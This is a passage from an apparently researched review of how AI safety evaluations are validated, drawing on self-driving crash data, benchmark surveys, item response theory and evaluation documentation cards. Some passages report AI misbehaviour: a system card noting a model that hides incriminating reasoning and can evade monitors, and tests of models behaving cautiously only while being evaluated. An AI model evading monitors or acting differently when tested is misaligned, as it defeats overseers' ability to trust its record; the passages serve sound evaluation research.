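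Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of the predictions made from WildChat for five models fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. The predictions were worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which WildChat's short, old conversations seldom contain. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for these behaviours as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all eight kinds of misalignment, since six of the eight are connected with tools and long tasks. Their second measure of error also shows a significant gap, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is unclear.

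### Disengagements and crash reports

Automated driving produces records of actual harm, such as crashes, whereas chat transcripts usually provide only text for a judge to assess. The cars can also be compared with human drivers. But a count of events can mislead anyone who doesn't know where the cars drove, how far they drove and who decided what to report.

Developers build an automated driving system for a particular operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which it is supposed to work. One system might handle city streets in dry weather but not motorways or snow. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this domain is part of any safety claim rather than a qualification to add later.

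For years, companies testing automated cars on California's public roads had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes these reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies, even though the figures could be used to rank companies by disengagements per mile.

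Suppose two companies use identical systems that disengage once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 1,000 miles downtown. Each company drives 100,000 miles. The first does 90% of its driving in the suburbs and reports 19 disengagements. The second does 90% downtown and reports 91. The second company looks nearly five times worse because it tested its cars on harder streets. A company could also lower its count by telling test drivers to take over less readily, which might make the testing more dangerous. The reports also left out some testing, including work in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

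Federal crash reports are closer to the harm people care about. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report qualifying crashes under its Standing General Order. These reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, so a company can have the most crashes just because it drives the most miles. Lin and colleagues add that early reports may be incomplete, that companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and that several reports may describe the same one.

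*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows that federal crash data need substantial preparation before analysis. Jang started with 3,773 filings and removed superseded reports, duplicates, and cases outside the study's scope, such as crashes in parking lots, which left 2,668 distinct incidents. Companies also recorded driverless cars differently. Waymo listed them as having no operator, while Cruise listed a remote operator. Selecting only crashes with no operator between 2021 and 2024 would yield 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

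Towing is an equally poor guide to severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is light. If every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appear to be about ten times as common among serious crashes involving automated cars as among those involving human drivers. If only tows of the other vehicle count, automated cars have no serious reversing crashes.

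The mileage used to calculate a crash rate must cover the same driving as the crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, but warns that the miles come only from California while the incidents come from several places. The incidents also include near misses that no human driver would report to the police.

### The miles needed

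In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. For severe outcomes, the answer was hundreds of millions of miles, according to a summary by Lin and colleagues.

Human drivers in the US have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Under the rule for tests with no failures, an automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A realistic fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, and small improvements are much harder to detect. The fleet would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one.

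Claims about more common outcomes can be tested with far fewer miles of driving. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 3.77 per million miles, so a fleet could show that it was below this rate after less than a million miles without such a crash. The number of miles driven therefore means little unless the claim specifies the outcome.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the areas where it operates. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers, so it is clearer that the reduction is large than exactly how large it is.

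| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rates vary more between cities than Waymo's do. Comparing the San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would shrink the reduction from 90% to 66%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each city, since dense districts tend to have more crashes.

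Crash rates also depend on what is counted. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the comparable human benchmark is the crashed-vehicle rate. Measured against the crash rate instead, an automated fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

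Waymo evaluates its own safety record, but it publishes the mileage and crash identifiers that others need to repeat the calculation, and the underlying crash reports are compulsory. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. Its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The IIHS team is not entirely independent of Waymo, since its lead researcher and Waymo staff both helped write the methodological checklist that Waymo follows.

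The IIHS study's headline result covers a broader outcome, crashes that the study estimated a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, and human drivers had 4.06. In San Francisco, the reduction was only 35%, far below the 90% in Waymo's newer figures for injury crashes. Both can be right because the outcomes, years and methods differ, but either figure alone gives a poor idea of Waymo's record there. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At their rate across all four cities, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, too few to support any conclusion about Austin.

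In the study, 159 of 736 crashes were judged reportable. Carrier Management (2026) gives the split as 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for the rest. These counts can't be used to rank the companies by safety because only Waymo had usable mileage data. Zoox may have had fewer reportable crashes than Waymo because it was safer or just because it drove less.

Another objection is that crash data for human drivers miss many accidents. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, which still supports the conclusion.

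Average human drivers may also be too easy a comparison, because they include drunk people and people in old cars. Insurance claims partly address this problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

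Some of Waymo's cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang found that 28% of reportable crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers and 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers, though trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and speed. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. Airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction.

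Objections about where and when the result applies are harder to answer. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. It also combines many software versions, so millions of earlier miles could keep the overall crash rate low for a while after a dangerous new release. 271.3 million miles are still too few to compare rates of fatal crashes. At the national rate, average drivers would be expected to have about 2.7 fatal crashes over that distance, with about a 7% chance of having none. For this reason, Waymo doesn't report a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

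### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses operational records to compare systems should first write an evaluation contract, which states the assumptions that connect the records to the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and then asks which data could support it, rather than starting with whatever data a regulator publishes. The contract addresses five ways in which the data can fail to match the claim.

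| Possible mismatch | What the contract must state | For Waymo's injury comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability, and why the outcome represents it | Injury crashes represent safe driving |
| Exposure | The opportunities for the outcome to occur | Miles without a human driver |
| Domain | The conditions the claim covers | Ordinary streets in five urban areas |
| Capture | How people detect, classify and record events | Federal reports for Waymo, adjusted police records for people |
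| Governance | Who controls the data, who chose the comparison and who can check it | Waymo, with data that others can download |

The same entries show that the main weakness of OpenAI's study is in its governance. Its exposure (replies by the model) and capture (labels from a judge model) are clear, but only OpenAI can repeat the main calculation because only OpenAI has the conversations. Lin and colleagues recognise that the organisation with the best data often has the strongest interest in the result, but that excluding it may make a sound evaluation impossible. They recommend outside audits and controlled access to the data.

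The contract has no rule for how closely each entry must match the claim, so two evaluators could agree that Waymo's benchmark leaves out the time of day, which affects crash rates, and still disagree about whether that matters. Lin and colleagues describe the proposal as conceptual and have not tested whether contracts lead people to make better claims. The proposal is most clearly useful before deployment, because a company that doesn't record mileage or usage from the start may never be able to calculate a rate later.

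### Rare and hidden harms

Deployment records can validate a claim about an outcome if the outcome happens often enough to count, someone reliably records it, and the number of opportunities for it to occur is known. Injury crashes involving Waymo vehicles meet these requirements reasonably well, but many of the harms that worry AI developers do not.

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure, but a product with 100 million conversations would produce about ten of them. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing.

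Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for their true frequency. If all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that mention dangerous chemicals, for example, a million conversations from that group would contain about ten failures, instead of the 0.1 expected in an ordinary sample of the same size. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky. A failure that arises only when users get a new tool won't appear in old conversations, however the developer samples them.

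Other harms are common but go unrecorded. A parent who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose is unlikely to report the result. Driving data have similar gaps. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because the police records used for the human figures omit vehicles that weren't touched. This makes the comparison fairer, but if a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash doesn't count toward Waymo's rate. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that crash rates are an important measure of safety but one of many.

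Deliberate concealment is the hardest case because the model affects what gets recorded. OpenAI's judges often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better, but some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see. Measuring the flag rate again after release with the same monitor would not separate the two explanations. Developers could plant known cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts and count how many the monitor catches, but this works only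 if the planted cases are as well hidden as the real ones.

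## Surveys of many benchmarks

Few developers can check a benchmark score against records of what happened when a model was used. To judge many benchmarks at once, researchers either read the papers that introduce them or collect many models' answers and look for patterns. Reading the papers shows how often developers explain what their scores mean. Analysing the answers can reveal that a score mixes several properties, even if its developers believed it measured one.

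### 445 benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and human reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A group of 29 expert reviewers recorded how each benchmark's developers had defined the property they wanted to measure, chosen the test items, scored the answers and defended their conclusions.

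| What the developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the score reflects it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first row looks better than it is, because 47.8% of the definitions concerned properties whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of all benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. As for sampling, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. This can bias a test without anyone noticing. For example, exams taken without calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one is weak evidence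 of how the model handles larger numbers.

The reviewers often disagreed. Two of them coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time, which would happen if each reviewer made mistakes on 14% of papers. The formula for a judge's errors also applies to reviewers. At that error rate, the survey would report that 16% of developers used statistics even if only 3% did, though the 53.4% would hardly change. The real error is likely smaller, because statistical tests are probably easier to spot than most of what the reviewers looked for.

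Only 8.1% of the benchmarks (about 36) concerned alignment, so the percentages describe language model benchmarks in general. The survey also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

A more basic limit is that reviewers could judge only what the developers wrote. Some developers may have checked their benchmark carefully without reporting it, while others may have offered weak evidence that still counted towards the 53.4%. The survey therefore measures how well developers document validity, not how many benchmarks are valid. Still, an unreported check is of little use to someone who has to rely on the paper.

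Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies each of them to the invented chatbot company.

| Recommendation | For the chatbot company |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Write down which harms count and which the test leaves out |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Check that an answer's format does not affect the judge's marks |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample from the full range of prompts that customers send |
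| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Name the older benchmarks that supplied prompts, and their known faults |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some prompts private in case models train on the rest |
| Use statistics to compare models | Publish a margin of error with the 2% |
| Analyse the errors | Read the 20 harmful answers and look for common causes |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why these prompts and this judge reflect harmfulness |

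The survey suggests that developers should publish the completed checklist as an appendix and give a reason for each item they skip. It did not test whether benchmarks that follow the checklist predict behaviour better than those that don't.

### 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu et al.) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by whether people already knew about the risks being tested and how well they understood them. It puts 170 (81%) in the most familiar category, where the developers chose both the risk and the prompts in advance, as with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 are designed to find new ways to trigger a known kind of failure. Five test for problems that researchers have documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as distribution shift, and two can reveal risks that nobody had anticipated.

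Pass-or-fail rates are the only or main result in 166 of the benchmarks (79%), so an insult can count as much as a lethal dose. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 143 benchmarks (68%), each test consists of a single message and the model's reply.

A fixed list of known failures is still a good way to check whether a repair worked, and pass-or-fail marks are easy to compare. But the results can mislead when someone reads them as a measure of safety in general, so the most important figure for documentation is that only 72 benchmarks (34%) include a statement of which risks they leave out. Nearly all (94%) include some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. A buyer can work out what to test next from "we did not test conversations longer than one message", but not from "no test can guarantee safety",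 which is true of every benchmark. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their exact counts as indications of a trend.

The first three of their ten recommendations are to document blind spots, search for unfamiliar failures, and treat known machine learning problems as safety problems. The next three, on risk, are to weight failure rates by how often people make each kind of request, justify severity levels, and allow for uncertainty. Finally, they recommend that developers define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record exact versions of everything, draw on real conversations, and revise the benchmark with the people it concerns.

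A test can overstate harm, as the invented chatbot's does if few customers are hostile. A benchmark's failure rate is therefore not always a lower bound on the risk in use, though Yu and colleagues advise treating it as one and adding a safety margin, as engineers do.

To show that the recommendations are practical, they built a small benchmark of conversations about mental health with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5. This difference comes from the assumption that ChatGPT has a 59% share of use and Claude 3%. Both models fell below the benchmark's standard equally often (12.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol is about a third *less* harmful per conversation, since its 14-fold potential harm is spread over about 20 times the use. The 14-fold figure could help a health agency decide which company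 to approach first, but nearly all readers would take it to mean that Claude is much safer, which would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

### Difficulty, discrimination and a hidden scale

Surveys of papers can't show whether a benchmark's items belong together. Item response theory, which testing organisations use for exams such as the GRE, approaches this through the answers. It gives each test-taker a position on a hidden scale, written θ, and gives each item two numbers. The difficulty, *b*, is the position at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. In the most common version,

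chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

In a safety benchmark, the test-takers are models, and passing usually means refusing a harmful request. The table gives a model's chance of passing each of three invented items.

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Model at −1 | Model at 0 | Model at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0 | 3 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Blunt | 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
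| Easy | −3 | 1 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Software estimates all these numbers together from a table of which models passed which items. An item is difficult if few models pass it, and it discriminates well if the models that pass it also tend to do well on the other items.

The information an item gives about a model's position depends on *a*² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. For the model at 0, the sharp item is 36 times as informative as the blunt one. Items that nearly every model passes give almost no information about which model is better. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found this problem in HELM Safety, Stanford's suite of benchmarks. Four of its datasets might measure the tendency to refuse harmful requests, but models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of them, and only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the models.

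The theory also provides a way to check whether one scale is enough. If it is, a model's position on that scale should predict its withheld answers about as well as positions on several scales would. For 81 models on HarmBench, three scales predicted the withheld answers better than one did. The three scales covered direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright scale differed most from the other two, perhaps because a model can recite a song only if it has memorised it. When the researchers removed the copyright items, two scales still did slightly better than one.

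Mixing the scales can create false differences between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse, 13 of the 398 items favoured one company's models. Only one did when the researchers matched models separately for each of the three kinds of request. They caution that this doesn't rule out real differences, since each estimate uses the items being tested.

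### Factors across eight safety benchmarks

The largest study of this kind comes from independent researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 items. They gave each model a position on a separate scale for each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few hidden factors that could explain why some of the positions rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

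| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores correlated at about −0.7 with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused more of the dangerous requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Averaging the three scores can hide this tradeoff. A chatbot that refuses everything would score 100 on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 0 on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67, the same as a far more useful chatbot that scores 70, 70 and 60.

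Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging makes the average more consistent, and 25 well-chosen items can then reproduce it much more accurately. But the average then measures strictness, so a chatbot that refuses everything would rank first.

Another possible explanation for the factors is the scoring method, because the three groups match the three methods in the last column of the table. AdvBench contains harmful requests much like HarmBench's, yet it is grouped with a health benchmark that also relies on matching phrases. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it is grouped with a test of truthfulness. The strong opposition between refusing and over-refusing makes sense with any judge, but the other two factors may partly reflect how answers are scored. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help to settle this.

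Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the factor names summarise patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs. Their statistical criteria gave different numbers of factors, and they consider only "at least two" to be robust, which is enough to reject a single safety score for these benchmarks.

The method's practical attraction is that it shortens testing. On several of the benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could rank models almost as the full test did. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that tests could be much shorter. The short tests rely on data from other models, so they assume that a new model resembles those models. Without that data, ten safe answers to ten random prompts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

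Item response theory can also flag suspicious patterns, such as a model that fails easy items but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models to be as cautious as possible during the test. When the models did this only on certain items, the method caught at least 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% when the models were cautious throughout, because a model that behaves better on every item looks like a safer model. Comparing each model with its earlier results caught 84% of those cases, but a new model has no earlier results. The method is therefore weakest against a new model that recognises the whole test and behaves well until it ends.

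### Reasoning ability and model size

Which factors appear depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. *BenchMIRT*, published by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten from a safety suite and six that tested general reasoning. The software did not use these labels, but it repeatedly found two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so they could not have found the same split. The two studies don't contradict each other, but neither establishes how many dimensions safety has.

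Including the reasoning tests showed that some safety benchmarks measure something other than safety. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning much more closely than they tracked safety. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber. A model that loses track of who did what can give an answer that looks biased without relying on a stereotype.

WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the safe result. Models with better reasoning tended to score lower, and a model can score well simply because it lacks the knowledge. If the score falls after an upgrade, the new model may be more dangerous, but its safety training is not necessarily weaker.

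A hidden factor can also partly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. This factor looks like general ability, but it was also correlated with each model's parameter count. Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects a model's abilities and those abilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. The largest factor in the structured model accounts for only 41%.

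The change seems to come from replacing the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. A version that did only this, and ignored size, also had a largest factor of 41%. Kearns instead credits the way the new model handles size. Adding size did give a better balance between fit and simplicity, but it is less clear that the new model predicts better. It had smaller errors than the main alternative on 12 of 19 withheld tasks, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

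The thesis covers no safety benchmarks, so it applies to them only indirectly. Researchers who find a factor and call it "safety" should check whether model size, general ability or the judge would explain it just as well.

### Rankings that survive a new test

Hardt argues that benchmarks often put models in the right order even when the scores themselves are unreliable, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Hardt also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the standard complaints, including that researchers tune their models to the tests and that results often fail to carry over to the real world.

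The main evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on Hardt's book, reports that models that do better on ImageNet also do better on many other datasets. For a severe test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that resembled ImageNet only in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

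Item response theory helps explain how this can happen. Suppose three models are at 0, 1 and 2 on a single scale. On items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, they pass 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. If someone rebuilds the test with items of difficulty 1, the rates fall to 27%, 50% and 73%, but the models stay in the same order.

This works because all the items lie on one scale. With two scales, the ranking can change whenever the mix of items does, and safety benchmarks have at least two. Ranking Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' models by HarmBench gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by OR-Bench-Hard. ImageNot also compared model designs that researchers had retrained for the new dataset, whereas a company buying a chatbot gets a model that is already trained.

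That difference seems to matter for language models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that model rankings on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed when researchers tested the models directly, but agreed much better after each model had adapted to the type of task. This suggests that some models had scored well because the format was familiar. Safety evaluators can't easily use the same method, because practice at refusing harmful requests would change the behaviour they want to measure, and customers will use the model without that practice.

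Rankings also contain noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that items were not independent, which undermines some uses of the scores. They warn that it is often unclear whether a difference in rank reflects ability or the way the evaluation was done. Even Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says, in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that it is unclear why benchmarks should produce reliable rankings.

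### Choosing a model and releasing one

A ranking is enough when someone has to choose one of several models for the same job. If the chatbot company is deciding between two base models, it needs to know which would give its customers fewer harmful answers, not the exact rate for either. Prompts that are a little too hard for both models will lower both scores but probably won't change the order. The company still has to check that the judge treats the two models alike and that the ranking reflects the right property for its use, since a crisis line and a recipe helper might reasonably choose different models from the same table.

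Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires knowing how often it will give customers harmful answers, not only how it ranks against other models. Suppose three models give harmful answers to 1%, 2% and 4% of the prompts in a benchmark, and to 5%, 10% and 20% of customers' prompts. The benchmark ranks the models correctly. But if the company will accept a rate of no more than 3%, two of the models would pass on their benchmark results even though all three exceed the limit with customers.

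Positions on a hidden scale can't fill this gap, because the scale has no natural zero. Researchers usually set zero at the average of the models they tested. If they added 50 reckless models and reset the zero, the original models' scores would rise even though their behavior hadn't changed.

Items chosen for ranking models can be the wrong ones for a release decision. Before their analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items that had no valid answers or that all the models had answered alike. This makes sense for comparing models, since such items can't distinguish between them. But if every model on the market explains how to make the same poison, the item that reveals this is essential for deciding whether to release a model, even though it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

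A company can use a ranking to argue that a new version of its chatbot is acceptable to release if the current version has an acceptable record with customers and the new one ranks better on every kind of harm that matters. That argument holds only if the two versions would rank in the same order on customers' prompts as on the benchmark's, and if the new version can't do anything dangerous that the old one couldn't.

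## Datasheets, benchmark cards and evaluation cards

Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks come without a statement of which risks they leave out. Researchers have proposed several standard forms to make such statements routine. A developer fills in fixed headings about a dataset, model, benchmark or test and publishes the completed form with it. Few of the forms have room for every condition that a score depends on, and none can ensure that the developer's entries are accurate.

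### From datasets to metrics

The earliest forms of documentation describe the parts of a test. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) describes datasheets as records of a dataset's origin, collection and intended uses, and model cards as standard reports of a model's performance. For the invented chatbot company, a datasheet would describe the 1,000 prompts but not the judge that marked the answers. A model card could give the 2% figure and the chatbot's intended users without explaining why those prompts are a fair sample of what users type.

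Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *BenchmarkCards*, designed a form for documenting a benchmark independently of the models tested on it. They count the metric and the processing steps as part of a benchmark, so the card's 30 fields cover how to calculate and interpret a score as well as where the items came from. Two fields, known limitations and out-of-scope uses, bear directly on validity. The example card for BBQ, a test of social bias, lists as limitations that it covers only certain kinds of bias and only US English.

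Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, proposed a short card for a model, with one row per benchmark result that lists the ability or safety feature, the benchmark, the metric and the style of prompting. They kept the card short because they think model cards take developers too long to write and are too technical for most readers. But a short card can leave out important details. When Dhar and colleagues filled one in for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the safety section had a single row with a score of 80.6, because the developers had published only an average over six datasets. A row could report "2% harmful" in the same way, without showing the much higher rate for hostile prompts.

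Two other forms describe how an evaluation works. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, so that outsiders can judge the quality of those tests. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) is more general and describes any evaluation under five headings (context, scope, structure, method and alignment). It applies them to a photograph-labelling test, a programming test and a test marked by a language model.

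Gipiškis and Kurasova's own card, from May 2026, is for explainable AI (XAI) metrics, which rate explanations of a model's output. It has fields for the metric's assumptions, its known failures and the ways to game it. Their worked example is a metric that gradually hides the parts of an image that an explanation rated as important and tracks how fast the model's confidence falls. An explanation method could game this metric by choosing parts whose removal makes the image look unnatural, because that would lower the model's confidence even if those parts didn't matter to its output. Safety benchmarks could also use a field for ways to game them. For the chatbot's score, the obvious entry is that refusing every request brings it to 0%.

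### The Evaluation Cards checklist and website

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to join these pieces in *Evaluation Cards*, which is separate from Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards. They screened 748 documents on AI evaluation, kept 52 from 2020 to 2025 and extracted 730 recommendations. They used these to build a five-part checklist covering the evaluation's design, preparation for the run, the run itself, later access and maintenance, and reporting.

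In principle, the checklist covers everything missing from the chatbot's 2% figure. A developer who completed it would name the attackers and threat scenarios in scope, the populations and settings that the test represents poorly, and the differences between the tested model and the deployed product. The developer would also report any checks on whether the model recognised the test, and list the events that should trigger a new test.

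The 52 documents address disclosure much more often than they address these conditions. Reporting and transparency come up in 44% of the recommendations. Only 11% concern the environment, a category that includes users, incentives and threat models, and 5% concern monitoring after release.

Reuel and colleagues also built a public website that applies part of the checklist to thousands of published results. They expected developers to ignore another form they had to fill in by hand, so the site takes its data from existing sources and includes only checklist items likely to appear in published documents. The results come from a community repository called Every Eval Ever, and the benchmark descriptions come from automatically generated versions of Sokol and colleagues' cards.

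The table compares four of the forms, with separate rows for the Evaluation Cards checklist and website.

| Form | Population | Deployment context | Threat model | Construct | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokol and colleagues: benchmark card | Languages, subject areas, differences between groups | Out-of-scope uses | No, only categories of risk | Goal and tasks | No |
| Dhar and colleagues: model results card | Languages | No | No | Name of the ability or safety feature | No field, but developers should update the card with each major version |
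| Gipiškis and Kurasova: metric card | Type of data only | Contexts to avoid | No, but ways to game the metric | Target property, with its definition | No |
| Reuel and colleagues: checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including triggers for a new test |
| Reuel and colleagues: website | Languages and subject areas | Out-of-scope uses | No | Goal and tasks | Maintenance status, which nobody has filled in |

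The last two rows differ most on the threat model. An appendix to *Evaluation Cards* lists every field that the site imports. The list has no field for attackers, their access or their effort, and none for the population to which a score should apply. It also omits Sokol and colleagues' field for differences between demographic groups. The only validity information the site imports is the benchmark's goal, limitations, out-of-scope uses, data source, quality checks and guidance on interpreting the score. The default view, meant for readers such as regulators, reduces this to what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended audience.

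### An address for every score

The site does improve on a bare score by recording exactly which test produced it. Reuel and colleagues replace the usual trio of model, benchmark and score with a path of five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the collection that published the result, the individual benchmark, the subset of items and the metric. In their example, the site records the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH as the accuracy on the advanced items of MATH-500, a benchmark in the MATH family, as published by the company Artificial Analysis.

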